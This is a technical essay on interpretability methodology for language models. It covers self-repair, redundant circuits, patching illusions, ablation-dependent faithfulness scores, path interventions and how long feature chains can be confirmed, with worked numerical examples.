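A test can fail even when the link is real, because later parts of the model compensate for what the researcher removed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts, and compared the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer with its total effect, which includes the responses of all later layers.

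For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement might also disrupt later layers. In one example, replacing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less when the replacement had already reduced it. At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, these responses together offset about 70% of the loss.

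Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same behavior in several families of models when they replaced single attention heads on ordinary text. They measure it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head's direct effect is 0.5 and replacing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the replacement.

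Some of this compensation has nothing to do with backup mechanisms. The final normalization divides the stream by a scale S, which usually shrinks to a smaller value S′ when a researcher replaces a helpful head. If nothing else responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, the direct effect changes by −0.5 and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. The 2% change in scale offsets almost 40% of the change in direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough because the fractions are so unstable.

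They also traced some of the repair to a few MLP neurons that partly cancel the head's contribution. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. The neurons differ between prompts, so a researcher cannot list them once and hold the same ones fixed for every prompt.

When later components compensate for an intervention, the logit changes much less than the direct effect does, and those components' own contributions move in the opposite direction. A researcher can confirm this by holding those components at their original values and repeating the test. If the effect then appears, the description was right about the link, but any claim it made that removing X would change the answer was wrong. Rushing and Nanda also advise against replacing a head's output with zeros, because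 this disturbs the normalization most. They suggest holding the normalization scale fixed or changing only selected paths.

### Redundant parts

In McGrath and colleagues' examples, a backup becomes stronger only after a researcher removes the original. Two chains can also hide each other's effects when both are active from the start. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use three logic gates to classify how parts combine. An AND gate requires every part, an OR gate requires any one part, and an ADDER gate sums the parts' contributions.

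A researcher can test a part in two directions. Noising starts from the normal run and replaces the part's activity with activity from an altered text. Denoising starts from the altered run and restores the part's normal activity. For a gate with two equal parts, the output changes as follows:

| Gate | Replace one part in the normal run | Restore one part in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
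| OR | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Noising misses the OR gate, because the other input keeps the output at 1. Denoising misses the AND gate. Most circuit searches use noising, so they tend to find only one of several redundant chains or, with some methods, none. Chen and colleagues run both searches and compare the connections they find. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those both find belong to ADDER gates. The two searches have to be equally strict, or some ADDER connections are misclassified. In the models they studied, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates joined paths for different functions that the task needs.

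A sign that two chains are redundant is that removing either one alone has no effect but removing both has a large effect. A large model has too many combinations to test them all, but redundant chains often start at the same token and raise the same logit, so their endpoints suggest which pairs to try.

Sometimes two chains look redundant only because the test records the model's answer and not its logits. Suppose each chain adds 3 to the logit for "basketball" relative to "football", and everything else contributes −1, for a total of 5. Removing one chain leaves 2, so the model still answers "basketball". Removing both leaves −1, which changes the answer. The chains look like an OR gate if we record only answers, but the logit differences show that their effects add. This is a good reason to record logit differences in every test.

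### Patches that open a dormant pathway

A test can also succeed when the link does not exist. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that copying activity from one prompt to another along a single direction can change the model's answer through a pathway that the model does not normally use for either prompt.

Suppose a part of the model has two coordinates. The first differs between the prompts but nothing later reads it. The second affects the output but is zero on both prompts. Prompt A gives (2, 0) and prompt B gives (−2, 0). Now copy A's value into B along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

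(−2, 0) + [(4, 0) · v] v = (−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2)

The second coordinate is now 2, a value it has on neither prompt, and the output changes. This happens because the patch moved the difference between the prompts from a coordinate that has no effect on the output into one that normally stays inactive. The result can be mistaken for evidence that the diagonal direction carries that difference.

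Makelov and colleagues found real cases, including a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to carry the order of two names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that patches in the residual stream are less likely to mislead in this way, and they validated one residual stream direction with further experiments on the mechanism.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad, because even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet it. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The two sides disagree about which patches count as illusions, but a researcher can check any patch without resolving that disagreement.

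The check is to copy the whole state at the same place. In the example, this changes (−2, 0) to (2, 0) and leaves the output unchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that if one splits a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can then have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the rest has an opposing effect. In the example, patching along the diagonal changes the second coordinate by 2 and patching along the perpendicular direction changes it by −2, so the total effect is zero.

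The excess is common when researchers train a direction to have a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the standard training method beat whole-state patching on almost all tasks just before the output, across 14 models. They also tested places inside the six smallest models, and the method beat whole-state patching at most of those places. Changing only the training objective, to aim for the effect the network itself produces, removed most of the excess. Training therefore explains much of the excess, which partly supports Wu and colleagues, but the example above shows that the geometry allows it with any method.

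Dictionary features are less exposed to this problem because their directions are trained to reconstruct activity, not to move the output. They can still be affected, especially at steering strengths the model never produces. If swapping in one feature's value moves the logits more than swapping in the whole state at the same position and layer, the result needs an explanation before it can count as support for a chain.

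### Fixed attention and the choice of layer

If both the graph and the test hold attention fixed, neither can detect effects that work by changing attention. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the second "Aunt" matters mainly because it directs a head to "Sally". If a graph gives "Aunt" little importance, a test that suppresses features at "Aunt" but keeps the head's attention fixed would wrongly support that result.

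The researcher can fix this by repeating the intervention with attention free to change. The difference between the two results is the part of the effect that runs through attention. But a larger effect with free attention is not necessarily a better estimate of what the model does. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran this comparison on their trained directions and found that most of the excess inside the network came through attention, including at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect. A patch can evidently make heads attend where they normally would not. The researcher should therefore report both results and run the whole-state comparison with attention free.

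Constrained patching also requires choosing the layer at which the intervention ends. Ameisen and colleagues usually try many layers and keep the one with the largest effect, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose an intervention has no effect, and measurements at 17 layers vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The largest will average about 1.8. In practice, neighboring layers give similar results, so the inflation is probably smaller, but it always biases the result in favor of the chain.

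The researcher can choose a layer in advance because the graph also implies where the effect should be largest. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" act mostly through features in layer 13 and beyond. If the constrained range extends past those later features, they can no longer respond, so the effect should level off before layer 13 and then shrink. If the graph doesn't indicate which layer to use, the researcher can choose one on some prompts and test it on others, or give the control feature the same choice of layers. If X looks strong only when its layer is chosen to maximize its effect and the control's is not, the apparent success came from searching over layers.

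### Scores that depend on the ablation

Researchers often summarize a circuit with one number, faithfulness, which measures how much of the model's behavior remains when they disable, or ablate, everything outside the circuit. Ameisen and colleagues cite work showing that these scores are highly sensitive to seemingly minor details of the ablation method.

The best-known circuit, in GPT-2 small, predicts the recipient's name when one of two people gives something to the other. If a text introduces Mary and John and ends with "John gave some milk to", the circuit continues with "Mary". In the original test, researchers replaced the outputs of all other attention heads with averages, and the circuit kept 87% of the difference between the two names' logits. The circuit's description also specifies which connections between heads matter. Replacing every connection outside the circuit gave an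 average score close to 150%, with enormous variation between prompts. A score above 100% means that the logit difference in favor of the correct name is larger in the isolated circuit than in the full model.

The result also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after taking the ratio. If the full model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 3 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1, then the average of the ratios is (300% + 33%)/2 ≈ 167%. The ratio of the averages is 100%, even though the circuit matches the model on neither prompt.

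The choice of replacement also affects what an intervention tests. Replacing a component's activity with zeros removes everything it does, including what it does on every prompt of the same type. Replacing it with an average over similar prompts keeps that common part, so the intervention tests only what distinguishes one prompt from another. Values from a single other prompt can push the model toward a wrong answer. One circuit for identifying the sport of a famous athlete worked when researchers replaced the activity outside it with averages, but its score fell to zero when they used activity from other prompts. A report on a chain should therefore state which replacement was used, which texts it came from, and whether the researcher changed whole nodes or only the links named in the description. It should also give results for individual prompts alongside the average.

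### Intervening on a whole path

Changing a node in the middle of a chain affects every path through it, including those outside the description. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, remove the effect of one complete path from the input embedding to the logits. For a path that runs through a, b and c, let x_a, x_b and x_c be their normal inputs and f_a, f_b and f_c the functions they compute. The changes to their outputs are

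Δ_a = −f_a(x_a)

Δ_b = f_b(x_b + Δ_a) − f_b(x_b)

Δ_c = f_c(x_c + Δ_b) − f_c(x_c)

The method passes each change only to the next component on the path, then adds Δ_c to the stream just before the unembedding. Everything else keeps its normal value. To swap in another prompt instead of removing the path, one sets Δ_a to the difference between a's outputs on the two prompts.

On the task with Mary and John, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in GPT-2 small's known circuit but only 47.6% of the connections. On a benchmark that measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the model's, where 0 is perfect, swapping paths scored 0.02 and removing them scored 0.28. On the larger Qwen-2.5, both versions did poorly, at 0.57 and 0.58. Brunello and colleagues suspect that their search found too few connections, since the number of possible paths grows very quickly with depth.

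The effects of single paths also do not always sum to their combined effect. If two paths each contribute 0.8 to a feature with a threshold of 1, the feature's activation is 1.6. Removing either path reduces it to 0, so each appears responsible for the whole 1.6.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Path*, handle the nonlinear step differently. They rewrite an MLP's response to its two inputs, the stream x and the attention output a, as

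MLP(a + x) = MLP(a) + MLP(x) + compensation

where the last term is whatever makes the equation exact. This lets them remove a path through one of the first two terms without changing the other. In GPT-2 small, they collected paths for skills such as repeating a sequence seen earlier in the text, and tested them on 500 samples per skill. Removing a skill's paths changed the model's output on almost all samples. Removing 500 random paths, roughly as many as a skill has, had far less effect.

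That control rules out that removing any 500 paths would break the skill. But its paths are not matched for strength, so removing equally strong paths for another skill might do the same damage. The compensation term can also contain the interesting part of a computation. For example, if a neuron responds only to "Michael" and "Jordan" together, and "Michael" arrives through attention, the first two terms are 0 and the compensation is the neuron's entire output. A test that follows only the separate terms would miss a chain that depends on such a combination.

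Both methods trace paths through attention heads and MLPs, each of which does many things at once. Applying these methods to a relational description would mean tracing paths through dictionary features instead, with a separate path for the activity the dictionary misses.

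## How long a chain can grow before interventions stop confirming it

Each link adds a claim that could be wrong, and an error early in a chain affects everything after it. To see how fast errors build up, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the 18-layer model and in its local replacement model, and compared their responses at each later layer. They held attention patterns fixed in both. The two models agree exactly before the change, so any later disagreement comes from how they respond to it.

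### Direction and size

One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. If c is the cosine similarity and r is the length of the predicted response divided by the length of the real one, then

normalized error = 1 − 2rc + r²

With c = 0.8 and an error of 0.4, r is either 1 or 0.6. Taken at face value, these averages suggest that the predicted response is about the right size or somewhat too small. For comparison, a prediction of no change has r = 0 and an error of 1.

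As predictions span more layers, their direction gets worse gradually, but their size becomes so inaccurate that Ameisen and colleagues call the effect catastrophic. If the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual responses fell to 0.5 and the predicted response were three times as long as the actual one, the normalized squared error would be 1 − 3 + 9 = 7, compared with 1 for predicting no change. Larger dictionaries reconstruct the model's activity better, but they predicted direction slightly worse and size clearly worse.

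The researchers suspect that normalization explains much of the error in size. In the original model, a change that increases the norm of the residual stream also increases the number the next layer divides it by, which weakens that layer's response. The local replacement model holds these numbers fixed, so this weakening doesn't occur as the change passes through later layers.

A long chain can therefore support "suppressing X lowers Z" better than "suppressing X lowers Z by 0.5". Even the sign of the change is uncertain for any single feature, because the cosine similarity describes the whole response. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, the component of the prediction perpendicular to the actual response is three quarters as long as the component along it. The next feature in the chain might pick up almost none of that error or most of it.

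### Why the errors don't simply multiply

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that every layer multiplied the agreement by 0.8:

| Layers after the change | Agreement |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.11 |

This would be about right if each layer turned the predicted response away from the real one by the same angle, in a new random direction each time. Real errors can grow more slowly or quickly.

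They can grow more slowly because the residual stream carries the original change forward. Suppose the change has length 1, and each of the next five layers adds a vector of length 0.3, perpendicular to everything before it. A replacement model that missed all five responses would predict a vector of length 1, while the actual vector would have length √1.45 ≈ 1.2. The cosine similarity between the two would still be 0.83. A replacement model can therefore match the residual stream closely while completely failing to predict what the later layers do, which is what a chain describes.

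Thresholds can make errors grow faster, but they can also remove them. If a feature has a threshold of 1, a real input of 1.05 activates it but a predicted input of 0.95 does not, so an input error of about 10% becomes an activation error of 100%. If the real and predicted inputs are 0.5 and 0.4, neither activates the feature and the error disappears. Later layers may also compensate for an intervention in ways that the replacement model does not.

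The interventions on sports, acronyms and addition may have succeeded despite the measured decay partly because those tests were easier. Researchers usually changed whole groups of features and checked only whether a few targets that mattered on the prompt rose or fell, not by how much. Constrained patching also held the MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers, which left fewer layers in which errors could build up.

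Errors build up similarly in vision models when transcoders replace the MLPs altogether. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that an image classifier stays close to its original performance when transcoders replace only late layers, but gets worse when they replace every layer for every part of the image. *DifFRACT* warns that a small error in each block of an image generator can compound over 16 layers and four denoising steps, so it also compares the finished images.

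### Evidence that longer chains carry information

Chains of several links predict the effects of interventions better than single links do. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured how much the model's output distribution changed. A feature's total influence through chains of every length predicted these changes best, followed by its direct edge to the logit and then its activation. A feature that acts on the output only through other features has no direct edge, so a measure that ignores longer chains would count it as irrelevant.

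The rank correlation of 0.72 between influence and one feature's measured effect on another also supports longer chains. Few of the feature pairs that the researchers plotted combined a large influence with no effect, or a small influence with a large effect. But each removal covered only three layers, starting where the feature reads the stream, and the average over all pairs does not show how the correlation changes with distance.

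Neither result shows how long a useful chain can be, because total influence adds up chains of every length. Its advantage over direct edges could come entirely from chains of two links. A researcher could find out by cutting the sum short:

B_ℓ = A + A² + ⋯ + A^ℓ

Here A holds the normalized edge strengths, and B_ℓ counts only chains of up to ℓ links. If B₂ predicts the effects of removal better than B₁, and B₃ better than B₂, but B₄ no better than B₃, then chains of four links add nothing that the experiment can detect. This comparison would test a set of chains together, so an individual four-link chain could still be correct.

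### The dictionary affects the number of links

The same computation can have more or fewer links depending on the type of transcoder used to describe it. Ameisen and colleagues compared two graphs for the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the 18-layer model completes with "Denmark". The average path from a token to the logit had 2.3 links with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. One seven-link path in the per-layer graph consisted entirely of features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1.

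Repeating a feature may be useful to the model. In many models, the norm of the residual stream grows at every layer. If it grows by 5% per layer, it doubles in about 14 layers, so after normalization a signal written at the start has half its original strength. Later layers have to add the signal again to keep it readable, and per-layer transcoders show each addition as a separate feature.

Shorter chains are easier to trace as well as to read. If a dictionary has a 95% chance of containing any given feature, it has only about a 70% chance of containing all seven features in a chain. If one feature is missing, an error node takes its place and the chain breaks.

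However, the cross-layer graph omits more than repetition. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter chain misdescribes how the model reaches the answer.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a toy model to show how a transcoder can omit a real step in a computation. The model has four inputs, a to d, each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is "true" if a differs from b and c differs from d. Four neurons in the first layer compare the members of each pair. A single neuron in the second layer takes their outputs and fires only if both pairs differ. The model needs this second step, and removing the second-layer neuron destroys its answer. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced all 16 possible cases perfectly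 with eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight detect the four input combinations for which the answer is true.

The training penalty encourages this shortcut because it depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined into one. Nine decoder vectors of length 1 form a joined vector of length √9 = 3, whereas nine separate features with one such vector each have lengths that add up to 9. The penalty is therefore lower when an early feature writes to many layers than when new features activate in the later ones.

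The longer version on LessWrong looks for the same pattern in real models. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, but in the per-layer graphs they were spread fairly evenly across layers.

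The two tools also produced different explanations of how Gemma continues the MIT software license, in which "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer graph included features that fire on lists of present-tense verbs and promote more such verbs. Suppressing them changed the prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a license the researchers made up. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to these features and suggested that the model had memorized the text. The researchers acknowledge they can't be sure which explanation is right, because nobody knows the model's true circuit.

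They propose distinguishing repetition from a real step by breaking the connection between two layers and leaving the rest of the model alone. Suppose features for Copenhagen are active in layers 3 and 7. The researcher removes what layer 3 wrote from the input to layer 7, but lets every other layer read it. If layer 7 only repeats the signal, the model should still answer "Denmark". If layer 7 turns the signal into something new that the answer depends on, the answer should change. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence, since a backup path could also preserve it.

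Merging links in a chain improves the description if the links only repeat a feature, but makes it worse if they transform the feature. Before merging links, a researcher should test whether each connection repeats or transforms the feature.

### Counting links and layers

The number of links in a chain shows how many separate claims it makes, but not how much unmodeled parts of the network can interfere, which depends on the number of layers it spans. A single cross-layer link from layer 1 to layer 17 is one claim, but it has to hold while the 15 layers in between act on the stream. A per-layer chain over the same distance might have eight links, each of which the researcher can test separately. The results on direction and size measure distance in layers, so they do not imply that a chain fails after a certain number of links.

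A feature can also appear to span more layers than it depends on. A crosscoder is a dictionary that represents several layers with one shared set of features. *fmxcoders* (2026) finds that the decoder vectors of standard crosscoder features look evenly spread across layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively determine each feature's activation. Researchers should therefore measure which layers determine a feature's activation instead of inferring its span from its decoder vectors.

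### Some features make more reliable links

Whether interventions confirm a chain depends on its features as well as its length. An intervention measures how an output responds to a change, and a transcoder can match an MLP's output while getting the response wrong. For example, x² and x are equal at x = 1, but if x rises to 1.1, the first becomes 1.21 and the second 1.1. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) therefore compares the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input.

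The match came mostly from what the researchers call neuron features, whose encoder and decoder vectors point in nearly the same direction as those of one neuron in the MLP. Other features matched the MLP's responses less well and were less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start. In a dictionary of 32,000 features, about 7,600 of the 8,100 neuron features had a close match in another run, compared with about 2,200 of the remaining 24,000 or so.

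Neuron features account for over half of all feature activations in the late layers of the Gemma 3 models but are much rarer in early layers. Interventions may therefore be more likely to confirm chains near the output than chains of the same length near the input. Nobody has tested this directly, since the study compared responses one layer at a time.

Restricting a chain to neuron features would leave out many features worth describing. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the transcoder feature chosen for a phrase fired on it 75.6% of the time, but the chosen neuron almost never did. It is better to note which links pass through neuron features and test the others more thoroughly.

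### How long the model's own chains are

A description does not need 20 links if the model itself uses only three. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues measured how much paths of different lengths contribute to a two-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs. These paths are not stored anywhere as separate numbers, so the researchers isolated them by running the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save its attention patterns.
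2. Run it again with those patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream instead. Only the direct path from the embedding to the unembedding reaches the logits.
3. Run it with the same patterns, but add the outputs saved in step 2. The heads that produced them had read only embeddings, so the logits now include the direct path and all paths through one head. Save the heads' new outputs.
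4. Repeat, each time adding the outputs from the previous run. Each repetition allows paths through one more head.

The algorithm is easy to follow if every vector is a single number. Suppose the embedding is 1, the head in the first layer outputs twice what it reads, and the head in the second layer outputs three times what it reads.

| Paths allowed | First head adds | Second head adds | Final stream |
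|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path only | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Up to one head | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Up to two heads | 2 | 9 | 12 |

The direct path contributes 1, the two one-head paths together contribute 5, and the two-head path contributes 6. Elhage and colleagues recorded the model's prediction error after each run instead of the final stream. The paths through two heads reduced the error only slightly, so the researchers concluded that the direct path and the one-head paths mattered most.

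The result covers only paths that carry information to the output. The algorithm holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't count the steps that produced them. For example, an induction head's attention pattern depends on an earlier head, but the algorithm counts the induction head's output as a one-head path. Elhage and colleagues also expected paths through several heads to matter more in larger models.

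In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied a much larger model, the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time on ten grade-school math problems and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect on the layers after it, but doing so changed the prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer. So the late layers seem to work mostly in parallel, each adjusting the output directly.

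If so, chains through many features in the second half should be uncommon, and a feature there should often be only one or two links from the logits. But the finding concerns whole layers, and a chain of a few features could be too small a part of a layer's activity to show up. When the researchers measured direct effects between pairs of layers, they found isolated strong connections, some between distant layers.

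They also tested whether harder problems lead to longer computations. A question such as "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands?" seems to require finding the country before the capital, so questions with more steps should use later layers. They found no such shift in 20 examples for each number of steps, and none for more difficult math problems. However, smaller models that they trained from scratch on math did use more layers for later steps. The result in Llama may therefore reflect how it was trained, not a general limit of transformers.

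The number of layers in a model is also a poor guide to the number of steps in its computation. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to each layer of the deeper 14B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. If so, a chain in the larger model might cover more layers without containing more distinct steps.

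A computation can involve very many chains even if each is short. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for small subgraphs that reproduce a model's predictions. They started at the final position and repeatedly added the connection that makes up the largest share of its target's input. In ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, about 0.1% of the connections, mostly in early layers, were enough to recover the most likely token. With about 1%, the subgraph recovered 40 to 60% of the total probability. Recovering the rest required many more connections, increasingly from later layers.

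For a text of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, the full graph has about 5 million connections, so 0.1% is about 5,000. Kervadec and colleagues suggest this as the smallest scale at which a circuit can be basically faithful. The exact size depends on their method, which selects connections by magnitude rather than measured effect and sets the rest to zero, so a better search could find a smaller subgraph. Even so, a single chain of four or five links is unlikely to account for a whole prediction. It can correctly describe one contribution to the prediction, and researchers should test it as a claim about that contribution.

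The subgraphs also had to be larger when the model was less certain and when its top token was rarer. These correlations were weak to moderate, averaging 0.22 between uncertainty and the amount of computation. A chain that passes on prompts with common, predictable answers may therefore fail on harder ones, which involve more of the model.

### Reporting the longest confirmed chain

There is no single length at which chains stop working, because the answer depends on the model, the dictionary and the test. What a researcher can report is the longest chain that passed a stated test. Suppose a description says that X raises Y, Y raises Z, Z raises W, and W raises the logit for "basketball" relative to "football". The researcher suppresses X on 50 new prompts, and makes an equally large change to an unrelated feature as a control. These invented results show what the report would contain:

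| Target | Links from X | Layers from X | Measured effect ÷ predicted effect | Prompts with the predicted direction | Effect ÷ control's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 50 of 50 | 9 |
| Z | 2 | 7 | 0.70 | 46 of 50 | 6 |
| W | 3 | 12 | 0.35 | 41 of 50 | 3.5 |
| Logit difference | 4 | 15 | 0.10 | 28 of 50 | 1.1 |

Before the experiment, the researcher sets a threshold. For example, the effect must go in the predicted direction on at least 80% of prompts, be at least three times as large as the control's, and be between half and twice the predicted size. Under this threshold, the longest confirmed chain has two links and spans seven layers. Without the requirement on predicted size, it has three links and spans 12 layers. Both results are worth reporting, since predictions of direction should hold over longer chains than predictions of size. The effect on the logit difference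 fails with or without that requirement, because guessing would give the right direction on about 25 prompts.

Every earlier target must also respond as predicted. If W did but Z did not, X would probably be reaching W by another route. Confirming the first link counts for little when attention is fixed. A small effect counts as a failure only once the researcher has ruled out redundant paths.

The report should name the dictionary and describe the prompts, including how confident the model's predictions were and how common the predicted tokens were. It should also give the number of chains tested at each length. If an unrelated chain has a 5% chance of passing, about two out of 40 unrelated chains will pass by luck, and reporting only those two would be misleading.

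When a chain is too long to confirm in one test, a researcher can anchor a feature in the middle to both ends. Suppose six links connect "Jordan" to the logit for "basketball", with a feature M after the third. Replacing "Jordan" with another name tests the three links from the token to M. Restoring the original name and suppressing M tests the three links from M to the logit. Each test follows an effect through three links instead of six, so errors build up over fewer links.

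Passing both tests does not confirm the whole chain. For example, replacing the name might lower M from 2.2 to 2, while the next feature responds only if M falls below 1. To check the connection, the researcher replaces the name again but holds M at its original 2.2. If the logit difference recovers much of what it lost, the effect of the name passes through M. If it doesn't recover, the researcher should report two confirmed chains of three links that meet at M, rather than one chain of six.
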